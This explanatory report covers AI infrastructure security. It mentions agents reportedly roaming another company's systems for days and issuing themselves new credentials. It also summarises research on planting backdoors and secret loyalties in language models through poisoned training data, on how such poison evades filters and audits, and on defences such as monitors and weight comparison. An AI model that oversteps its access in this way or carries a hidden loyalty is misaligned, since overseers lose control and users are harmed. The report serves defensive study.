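Cloud providers separate customers from one another in several ways. A virtual machine gives each customer what looks like a separate computer with its own operating system. Containers start faster and use less memory, but those on one machine normally share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can expose all of them. In July 2025 Wiz reported a flaw in Nvidia's software for running containers on AI chips. An attacker could exploit it with a malicious container to take over the whole machine, including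 other customers' data and models. Nvidia issued a fix that operators had to install.

The chips can leak data too. Researchers at the security company Trail of Bits showed in 2024 that some graphics chips from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm did not clear part of their memory between programs. The researchers used this flaw to read data left by another program and reconstruct a language model's replies. In 2025, a University of Toronto team changed single bits of a model stored on an Nvidia A6000 graphics chip by repeatedly reading certain memory locations, which disturbed neighbouring ones. In the worst case, one changed bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80 percent to almost zero. Error-correcting memory prevents this attack but slows the chip somewhat. A provider can avoid both problems by giving each customer a whole chip and clearing it afterwards, but this wastes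 capacity when customers need only part of one.

Confidential computing aims to protect customers even from the cloud provider. The processor encrypts a customer's data in memory and holds a secret key that its manufacturer can vouch for. Before sending any data, the customer asks for proof of what software is running. The processor computes a fingerprint of that software and signs it with the secret key, and the customer checks the signature. Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that confidential computing usually slowed language models on Nvidia's H100 chip by less than 10 percent.

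The protection fails if anyone extracts the secret key. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to watch data travel between a server's processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypted that data, but the same data at the same memory location always produced the same encrypted result. The researchers recovered the secret keys from these patterns and could then forge the proof, so that a customer would believe an unprotected machine was protected. They also showed how to undermine the guarantees of Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the main processor.

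An attacker needs physical access to the server to do this, so another customer could not do it over the internet. Intel and AMD say they did not design these protections to withstand physical attacks. That leaves a serious gap for customers who want protection from the cloud provider, because its staff can reach the servers. Confidential computing still makes spying harder for an administrator who works remotely, but customers have to trust whoever controls the building.

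### Which safeguards would have limited each incident

Developers can "pin" a package by naming the exact version they want. A lock file also records a cryptographic hash of each package, a short fingerprint that an attacker cannot feasibly match with a different file. Pinning Trivy to a clean copy would probably have stopped the attack before it reached LiteLLM, and pinning LiteLLM protected many of its users. But version labels alone are not always enough, because anyone who takes over a project on GitHub can attach an old label to new code.

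Pinned software also keeps its old flaws until someone updates it. As a compromise, PyPI suggests that installers ignore any release less than, say, three days old, except for urgent security fixes. That delay would have protected users from the malicious releases of both LiteLLM and telnyx. But it depends on someone else finding the malware in the meantime, and in LiteLLM's case a user found it after installing the release straight away.

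Short-lived credentials would have helped LiteLLM more directly. PyPI can give a build system a publishing password that expires within minutes, so a thief has little time to use it. LiteLLM's permanent password remained valid until someone cancelled it. A separated build system would have kept any publishing password away from the scanner. LiteLLM has since adopted both measures. An attacker who takes over the publishing step can still release malicious code, so that step needs the strictest protection.

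A signed release carries a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Attackers who had LiteLLM's publishing password but not its signing key could not have signed their versions, and users who checked would have noticed. The check would not have helped if LiteLLM had kept the signing key with the stolen passwords. A signature also does not prove that software is safe. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers inserted malicious code into the build system of SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. SolarWinds then signed the corrupted update and sent it to thousands of customers.

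OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face through a dataset, so pinning and signing would not have kept them out. Stronger separation would have limited them most. If the machines that processed outsiders' files had held no credentials for other systems, the agents would have found it much harder to reach those systems. Short-lived credentials alone would have offered less protection, since noze reports that an agent obtained a key that let it issue itself new ones. Hashes helped after the attack, when Hugging Face used them to compare its published software with the recorded originals.

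Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and decoy systems. Agents have trouble telling these from real ones, and employees have no reason to use them, so any attempt to use them strongly suggests an intruder.

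## Sabotage of a model that many people use

An attacker with the access that OpenAI's agents gained at Hugging Face could have tried to corrupt a popular model. A corrupted model is harder to inspect than a corrupted program, whose code an engineer can read. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and nobody can find a hidden instruction simply by reading them.

Developers pretrain a model on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, then post-train it on smaller and usually private datasets so that it follows instructions and uses tools. An attacker can interfere at either stage, and the access they need depends on the kind of harm they intend.

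### Degradation, backdoors and secret loyalties

General degradation makes a model worse at most tasks. Someone who can alter the training code could cause it quietly, but an outsider who can only plant bad text needs a lot of it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupt. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. If ε is the corrupted share of the text and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, the results roughly followed

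Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where C and a varied with the model's size and the length of training. If the training objective changes smoothly with the corrupted share, a should be 2, so a tenth of the corruption would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues propose a mechanism that would push a below 2, in which case small amounts of corruption do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Still, they corrupted larger shares of the text than researchers who study backdoors do.

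Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider degradation fairly easy to detect because benchmark scores fall. That is true if someone damages a finished model, since the developer can compare it with earlier scores and saved copies. Damage to a new model during training is harder to detect because the developer has no undamaged version to compare it with, and a model that is 2 percent worse than it should be looks like one whose engineers chose poor settings.

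An outsider who posts text online, a publisher who uploads a doctored model, or an employee who handles post-training data may plant a backdoor. The backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, so ordinary tests miss it because they do not contain the trigger. If the trigger is one particular string of ten lowercase letters, a tester would have to search 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possibilities.

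A secret loyalty makes a model covertly serve one party's interests. The most advanced form needs no trigger, and the model pursues those interests in whatever way suits the situation. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that planting text on the web could produce this form, because it may require precise changes to the model's behaviour. An insider is therefore more likely to be responsible. Banerjee and Aarne single out senior executives, who can often override security controls. Testers have no fixed trigger or forbidden output to look for, and each slanted answer may seem defensible on its own.

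Banerjee and Aarne wrote that current models lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker in this way. The attack on Hugging Face makes that judgement less certain. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal through another company's systems for days, though they were not acting for an outside party.

### The 250-document experiment

Until 2025, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1 percent would be 10 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant.

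In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained the larger models on more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

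Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training tokens.

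Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In the fine-tuning tests, increasing clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The experiment left open whether the result would hold for the leading commercial models, which were much larger than any the researchers trained from scratch. Nobody had tested whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, and further training on clean text did weaken the language-switching version. Producing gibberish is also far simpler than finding a customer's passwords and sending them to an attacker, and Souly and colleagues said that more complex behaviour might need more data.

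### What the 2026 experiments added

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied the questions about post-training and complexity in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then post-trained the models on clean data to work as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. In one version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic.

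The backdoor survived, and when poison made up 0.1 percent of the text, the largest model ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts, compared with 51.9 percent for the middle model and 13.1 percent for the smallest. These figures overstate how often the attack works on a single try, since a prompt that works 8 percent of the time will work at least once in 32 tries about 93 percent of the time. They are still relevant because an attacker whose trigger keeps occurring gets many tries. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the largest model's rate was only 10.5 percent.

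That 0.1 percent amounted to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare string, the backdoor worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single training run. The attack was much weaker than the one in the 2025 experiment, even though it used ten times as many documents. The effects of poisoned pretraining data can persist and lead a model to take a dangerous action, but 250 documents are probably not enough for every kind of backdoor.

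Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, also found a higher threshold in fine-tuning. They trained agents to send a user's passwords to an attacker once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 training runs, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as in the 2025 experiment. But no attack worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success was common only with about 1,000 or more. If the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, the agents often misbehaved without the trigger too, which would expose the attack.

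An outsider also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for someone who posts comments on web pages. About 3.4 percent of pages had comments, text extraction preserved 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the developers' filters:

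0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13 percent

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues think automated commenting could reach that many. They simulated the posting and filtering, so they did not test whether websites would notice such a campaign. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In these tests, rewriting removed gibberish attacks like the one from 2025, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

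Experiments have produced conflicting results on how a model's size affects its vulnerability. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival and found that larger models kept less of it after post-training, from about 40 percent in a model with 65 million weights to under 15 percent in one with 709 million. A general preference and a triggered command may respond differently to post-training. Neither result shows what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

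### A model loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited kind of secret loyalty to see whether auditors could find it. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. When a user with extreme views proposed a violent act that would help this politician, the models encouraged it. The models were supposed to refuse if the act would help a different politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

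The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to activate it and in at most 1 percent of those about other politicians. Instilling it took many more examples than creating a simple backdoor, which the same training method did with fewer than 1,000.

The auditors could talk to the models but could not see their weights or training data. They asked the models about hidden loyalties, wrote the beginning of a confession for them to finish, and had them play both sides of a conversation. These methods found nothing, even when the auditors knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. Once the auditors knew which politician to ask about, the best method succeeded 17 percent of the time. Each rate comes from only 30 attempts, so small differences between methods mean little, but the methods failed consistently across all three model sizes.

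This loyalty still had a fairly narrow trigger, so it was closer to a backdoor than to the scheming that Banerjee and Aarne describe. A loyalty that affected more conversations would give auditors more chances to detect it, but a more capable model might hide it better.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training on a research project. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that he had disrupted work on more than 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. They also made the unconfirmed claim that he had hidden code in shared model files to make colleagues' training runs go wrong.

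ByteDance called the figures seriously exaggerated and said that the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also said that the intern had worked in its commercial technology team, not in its AI laboratory as his online profile stated. In November it sued him for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. That is much less than the rumoured loss, but a company may have little reason to sue an intern for more than he could pay.

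The case is evidence that a junior employee can disrupt training, but ByteDance is the source for the extent of the damage. The company says the employee disrupted research but did not insert a backdoor or harm the public. Failed training runs are common in AI research, so colleagues may blame their own code for some time before they suspect sabotage.

### How a fault passes to later models

Few developers train a model from scratch. Cursor, for example, made its Composer 2 model by further training an existing one, Kimi K2.5, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Nobody has reported a backdoor in Kimi K2.5, but any fault in a model like this could reach the users of every product built on it.

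Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three coding models that made them send out a file of passwords when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models further on clean data, as an unsuspecting customer would. Fine-tuning on examples of good work cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then changed the rates by no more than one percentage point, within the noise for 100 test cases. A likely reason is that the trigger never came up during this training, so nothing penalised the bad behaviour. When the researchers strengthened the backdoor before the clean training, it still worked 76 percent of the time in one model afterwards.

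A backdoor can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", often to get a smaller and cheaper model. Presumably, the backdoor would pass to the student only if its trigger appears in those outputs. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) cites work by De Muri and colleagues in which standard backdoors mostly failed to transfer because their triggers were too rare.

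A model can pick up a behavior from another model's outputs even when those outputs don't show it, which researchers call subliminal learning. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model on number sequences that the teacher had written, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that this works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. A company that makes several models from one base is therefore more exposed than a rival that trains a different model on the company's outputs.

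*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* also used number sequences, and found that knowledge of a benchmark passed to the student but a backdoor that caused refusals did not. It attributes this to a broad trait slightly changing all of the teacher's outputs, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present. If so, a general bias or a broad loyalty would spread through distillation more easily than a narrow backdoor. None of these experiments tested a loyalty directly.

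### Checking the data and controlling access to training

Data provenance means recording where each piece of training data came from and who changed it. Good records let a developer exclude doubtful sources and work out which models used poisoned data once someone finds it, but they do not show which data is poisoned. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed most comment pages but treated planted comments much like natural ones. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiment read like ordinary technical documents.

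A more direct check is to have another model read the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate samples of their training conversations for suspicious content, and it found poisoned examples that talking to the finished model would not have revealed. Its precision fell as poisoned examples became a smaller share of the data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into an attack that survived 11 defences of this general kind, including one that paraphrased every example. Screening data is therefore useful against crude attacks but unreliable against careful ones.

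Access control limits who can change the data, code and weights. It matters most in post-training, where the data are mostly private and an attacker usually needs inside help. Banerjee and Aarne also worry that someone could train a corrupted model separately and swap it for the real one. Developers can prevent this by signing each saved version of the weights, as they would a software release, but a signature cannot reveal poison that was in the training data from the start. Support for access control comes more from general security experience than from experiments, because poisoning studies assume that the attacker already has access and measure what happens next. Controls also need to apply to executives, who have the most power to install a loyalty in the model and could otherwise exempt themselves.

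### Audits and comparisons between models

Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that questioning a model is not enough to audit it. Auditors do better with access to the weights. Lamerton and Roger cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who detected some backdoored models from patterns in their internal activity, and Marks and colleagues, who used internal activity to find a hidden objective that direct questions had failed to reveal. Both teams studied models that researchers had corrupted on purpose, and an attacker who expects such an audit might train the model to evade it.

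Comparing models can help an auditor who does not know what to look for. Pallakonda and colleagues trained a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect one and compared the weights of the two, which exposed their backdoor. A site that distributes models could do this, but most customers could not. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a related test for subliminal learning. An auditor has the suspect teacher generate several unrelated datasets, trains a copy of one base model on each, and looks for a change in the weights that all the copies share. This change may reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for.

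Customers can more easily compare the answers of models from different companies. This may expose a broad political bias or a sudden drop in quality. It will not expose a backdoor unless the customer happens to use the trigger. Rival models also share some mistakes even when nobody has sabotaged them.

Customers can also inspect an agent's actions before they take effect. A monitor built by Pallakonda and colleagues screened each command with a small, fast program and passed suspicious ones to a language model. It caught every malicious command and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. But all the malicious commands were the same, so the test does not show how well the monitor would catch a different one. The monitor also could not help with a model that only gives slanted advice.

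### The lack of a proven case

Nobody has publicly demonstrated sabotage of a deployed frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the 250-document result does not prove that anyone could plant a complex data-stealing backdoor in such a model. Most of the experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model whose size OpenAI has not published, but like the other researchers, they knew what they had planted.

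Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are already happening. They cite a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on. Users could then reportedly bypass R1's safeguards. This is the closest thing to a real case, but the account comes from the people involved, and other testers easily bypassed R1's safeguards without any planted text. Proving that the text made the difference would require a copy of R1 trained without it.

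The absence of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because a good backdoor would leave no sign until someone used it, but it is better evidence that attackers usually have easier options. The thieves who corrupted LiteLLM stole people's passwords within hours, whereas someone who poisons web text may wait months for a developer to train on it and may never learn whether it worked. Banerjee and Aarne consider financially motivated criminals unlikely to attempt such sabotage, and expect states to become more interested as AI becomes central to weapons and government.

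Developers therefore have good reason to start signing weights, recording data sources and logging who changes a training run now. These defences cost little compared with training a model, and they also help to find accidental faults. Training a second, clean copy of a frontier model for comparison would roughly double the cost of training, which is hard to justify without a specific suspicion.

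## Hardening sites and systems

A signature on a model's weights stops a saboteur who swaps the file, but not a state that has bribed the person who holds the signing key. How much more protection a developer needs depends on which attackers it must keep out. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) proposed five security levels. Each level corresponds to an attacker that the system should probably withstand, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

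| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders | Approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
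| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks (from the draft SL5 standard) |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to a military takeover of the site. It rated how feasible each method was for each kind of attacker, then put each countermeasure in the lowest level where the attack it counters became feasible. The experts agreed more about what criminals could do than about what states could do, so SL4 and SL5 are less certain than the lower levels.

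RAND's ratings apply to one operation at a time. If a defence defeats 95 percent of operations, the probability that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A developer that many states want to steal from therefore needs a better defence than a developer that faces a single operation.

RAND considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, and set integrity and availability aside. Some of its measures help with those too, since restricting who can read the weights usually restricts who can alter them. But limiting outgoing data does not help when someone cuts the power, and a developer that reached SL4 could still lose its service if its cooling plant broke.

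### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories, government specialists and data-centre operators, wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, assumes a state attacker with up to $1 billion to spend. This first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, in five groups: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply-chain security.

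The network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it, the most sensitive models run in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single building. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, and every program must pass tests and carry a signature first. Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up S bytes and the limit is r bytes per second, copying them out takes at least

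t = S / r

At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, copying out the weights of a 2-terabyte model would take about 231 days, even if the intruder had the whole connection. If the laboratory needed more output and raised the limit to 10 megabytes per second, it would take about two days. The draft does not specify what the limit should be, and this method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the laboratory needs.

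The physical rules come from US standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They require shielding against radio leaks, entrances with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people inside at all times. They ban wireless devices, and they ban windows except where safety codes require them.

Machine security depends on AI chips that decrypt data only inside the chip and block access by the surrounding server. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products fall short, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory. Laboratories have to negotiate these features years in advance, because nobody can add them to a finished chip.

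The draft sorts every job into one of five levels of sensitivity, with background checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks can catch a spy trained by a capable state, and say government help may be necessary. The supply-chain rules cover suppliers' own suppliers and include X-ray inspection of critical hardware.

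These rules go beyond RAND's focus on theft, most clearly in protecting integrity. Chips must check that their firmware is genuine, and outside data must wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for poisoning and people review anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening cannot reliably stop sophisticated attackers. Careful attacks likewise passed the filters in the poisoning experiments.

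Availability is a stated aim but gets much less attention. The draft recommends several suppliers for critical parts but leaves open how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems of different secure areas. Some of its rules make outages more likely. For example, traffic between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. If each device is out of service 0.1 percent of the time and blocks traffic when it fails, the connection is down for about 17.5 hours a year, instead of 8.8 with one device.

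The draft also lacks measures specifically against misaligned AI, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to add later. Its list of attack methods includes physical intrusion but not drones or missiles. The most important gap for shared infrastructure is that the protected network has no public services. A laboratory could use the network for a model that does internal research, but to serve millions of customers it would have to keep a copy of the weights somewhere less secure. In the conference talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), the task force's co-leader listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all under SL5.

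### What levels developers meet

The public estimates of companies' security levels are rough and more than a year old. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) wrote that no company met SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She based this on her dealings with the companies, which do not publish their levels.

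METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve AI developers, which commonly include plans to secure model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted its own ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop most attackers from stealing weights, but not the most capable states. The standard does not correspond exactly to any of RAND's security levels.

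Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security level (SL) scale, pointed out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. The company recommended up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Nevo also wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most capable states.

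An incident in April 2026 is a reason not to assume that the levels have risen much since. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but contractors' access is one of the weaknesses SL3 is supposed to address.

### Protecting a site from drones

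Most industry security standards for data centres concentrate on limiting who can enter, as Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations told Stokel-Walker. This made sense when operators mainly feared thieves, dishonest employees and equipment failures, and could leave air defence to the state. Operators still seem to focus on controlling entry. AFCOM, a trade association for data-centre managers, reports that 84 percent of respondents had changed their physical security requirements in the past one to two years. The most common changes were better surveillance, stricter checks on contractors, and stronger perimeters and access controls. Better surveillance might help operators detect drones, but stronger fences would not stop them.

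Operators can limit damage by spreading out critical equipment within a site. Suppose a data centre needs nine generators and owns twelve. If all twelve stand in one yard, a single fire could disable them all. If they stand in four yards of three, the site can lose any one yard and keep running. The yards also need separate cables and switches, so firefighters can cut the power to one part of the site without shutting down the rest.

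Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute told Stokel-Walker that operators could build screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets or screens to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. Ukraine has gone further with its electricity transformers, using stone-filled barriers against fragments and concrete shelters against drones. A direct hit by a large missile can still destroy the equipment inside. Cooling plant is harder to enclose than a transformer because it needs openings to move large amounts of air or water, and each opening is a weak point.

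Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn of an approaching drone. Radio sensors miss drones that fly a programmed route without transmitting, and jamming does not stop a drone that needs no radio link. Even reliable detection may only give staff time to take shelter, unless somebody nearby can shoot the drone down.

Building underground would offer the best protection. A few operators already use old bunkers and mines, but Oleksandr Olshansky, whose Kyiv data centre Russia destroyed in September, considers deep underground construction largely unrealistic. An underground site would also still need power lines and equipment to release its heat at the surface, where an attacker could target them.

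### Why operators usually may not shoot drones down

The security company Flashpoint notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration classes drones as aircraft. Damaging an aircraft is a federal crime, and federal law also bans private radio jammers. Certain federal agencies may disable drones, and Congress gave trained state and local police some authority to do so in December 2025. But a private operator still has no legal way to defeat a drone in US airspace, according to Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers*. Other countries generally require official permission to disable drones.

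A jammer can disrupt phones, emergency radios and aircraft navigation outside the site, and bullets and broken drones can fall on people. Mistakes would also be common. Autonomy Global reports more than 13,000 unauthorised drone flights at power generation facilities in 2024. Few if any were attacks, so guards who fired at every drone would nearly always be firing at a harmless one, such as a hobbyist's drone or a delivery drone that had strayed off course.

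Uptime Institute's *Drones over data centers* (2026) confirms that aviation law severely limits what owners can do about drones, and notes that very few incidents at data centres have become public. These limits are reasonable in peacetime, but in war they leave an operator dependent on the armed forces, which may have other places to defend.

### The price of protection and the price of attack

Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI thinks an attack costs very little compared with the damage it can do. Rough figures support him. Estimates for one of Iran's Shahed attack drones usually range from $20,000 to $50,000, while a modern Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, or 80 to 200 times as much. Ukraine has narrowed the gap with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. These prices exclude the defender's radar, crews and failed shots, as well as the attacker's drones that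 never arrive.

An owner deciding whether to build a shelter should compare its cost with the damage it prevents, whatever the drone costs. Let p be the yearly chance of an attack, L the loss from a successful one, and f the fraction of that loss that the shelter prevents. The shelter is worth its yearly cost C if

p × f × L > C

If a $20 million shelter lasted ten years and prevented half of a $200 million loss, it would pay for itself if the yearly risk of that loss were above 2 percent. The shelter's price and effectiveness are invented because sound public figures are lacking, but whether a shelter is worth building clearly depends on location. The risk was far above 2 percent in the Gulf in 2026 but is presumably far below it in Indiana, where an owner who builds no shelter may be making a sensible decision.

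### Who should defend the sites

When owners decide how much to spend on security, they leave out harm to everyone else. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor for use in a future war. The backdoor does not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little reason to pay to find it. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that do not. These are good arguments for public rules or public money, because better information alone would not change these incentives.

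*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that governments should treat data centres as critical infrastructure, prioritise spreading them out geographically, and stop treating their protection as only a cybersecurity problem. Bisnow cites a Foreign Policy Research Institute report that found both US defence planners and technology firms unprepared to protect these sites. The US government's help has so far been more limited than the paper proposes. The FBI has increased its contact with data-centre owners about physical and digital threats, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

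Nevo proposes that the US government own SL5 data centres and run them with private partners, as it does with its national laboratories. The government would start with small prototypes that run models but do not pretrain them, then spend tens of billions of dollars on full-scale sites. Thiergart would rather the government reward companies that reach SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Her approach costs the state less and leaves more to the companies, but private companies cannot provide air defence or government-grade background checks.

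One objection to public defence is that taxpayers would pay to protect the property of some of the world's richest companies. Free protection could also encourage those companies to build in dangerous places, and missile batteries stationed beside data centres would be unavailable to defend hospitals or power stations elsewhere. Charging owners part of the cost would reduce the first two problems but not the third.

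American nuclear plants offer a workable model for dividing responsibility for security between owners and the state. Owners must pay for armed guards against attackers on the ground, but regulators do not require them to defend against an enemy state. In 2007 the regulator also declined to make them responsible for stopping attacks by aircraft, which it left to the military and other agencies. A similar rule for data centres would make owners pay for screens, separate generators and guards, and leave interception to the state. The rule would also need inspectors to check compliance. A RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules identified verification and enforcement as essential, along with clear requirements and capable institutions.

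### The cost to research

Tight security slows researchers down. Thiergart says that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that compartmentalising information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity unacceptably. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and few leading engineers want to move to a remote desert site. To reduce the burden, the SL5 draft applies its strictest rules only inside the weight enclaves and allows faster experiments elsewhere on the closed network. Training one model across several sites might still become impossible, because large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted disks.

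Protecting research ideas would be more disruptive than protecting weights. Someone can pass on an idea in a short conversation, without having to copy terabytes of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the scale to such ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. To stop a determined state from learning these ideas, laboratories would have to restrict what researchers publish and tell colleagues. This would harm science even if it kept the ideas secret. Outside auditors need the weights to find hidden loyalties, and they could also lose access unless the laboratory lets them work inside the enclave.

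Nevo proposes developing the tools now and putting them into use only when a model becomes important enough. This avoids most of the burden on research in the meantime, but it assumes that developers will recognise such a model early. Even if the task force meets its target, switching to SL5 would take up to six months, and a laboratory cannot take back weights stolen during that time.

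## Redundancy and recovery

After Russia destroyed his Kyiv data centre, Oleksandr Olshansky told Stokel-Walker that nobody designs fire-suppression systems to withstand a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. Operators can still prepare to manage without a site, even if they cannot prevent its loss.

Redundancy means having spare components that do the same job, diversity means having components that work differently, and recoverability is the ability to restore what was lost in an attack or accident. Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to write up doctors' consultations. If it runs the model on two servers, it can keep working when one fails. A flaw in software that the servers share would stop both, and the clinic would then need a different model on different software. Neither arrangement restores notes that an intruder has deleted. A server that mirrors another also copies deletions,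 usually within seconds, so the clinic needs an older copy that the intruder cannot reach.

Engineers measure recoverability by recovery time, which is how long the service is down, and recovery point, which is the moment of the last usable copy. Anything newer than that copy is lost. A firm that copies its records abroad every night could be running again within an hour and still lose a day's orders.

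### The arithmetic of three zones

Suppose each of three availability zones has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year, and repairs take so long that zones that fail in the same year are down at the same time. If the failures are independent, all three zones are down at once in one year in a million (0.01³).

Reliability engineers allow for common causes with a factor β, the share of a component's failures that disable all its spares as well. If p is the chance that one zone fails, then approximately

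P(all three fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is one in a thousand and the second is less than one in a million. If a tenth of failures share a common cause, total loss is therefore a thousand times as likely as it would be if all failures were independent. A fourth zone would hardly help, because it would shrink only the second term.

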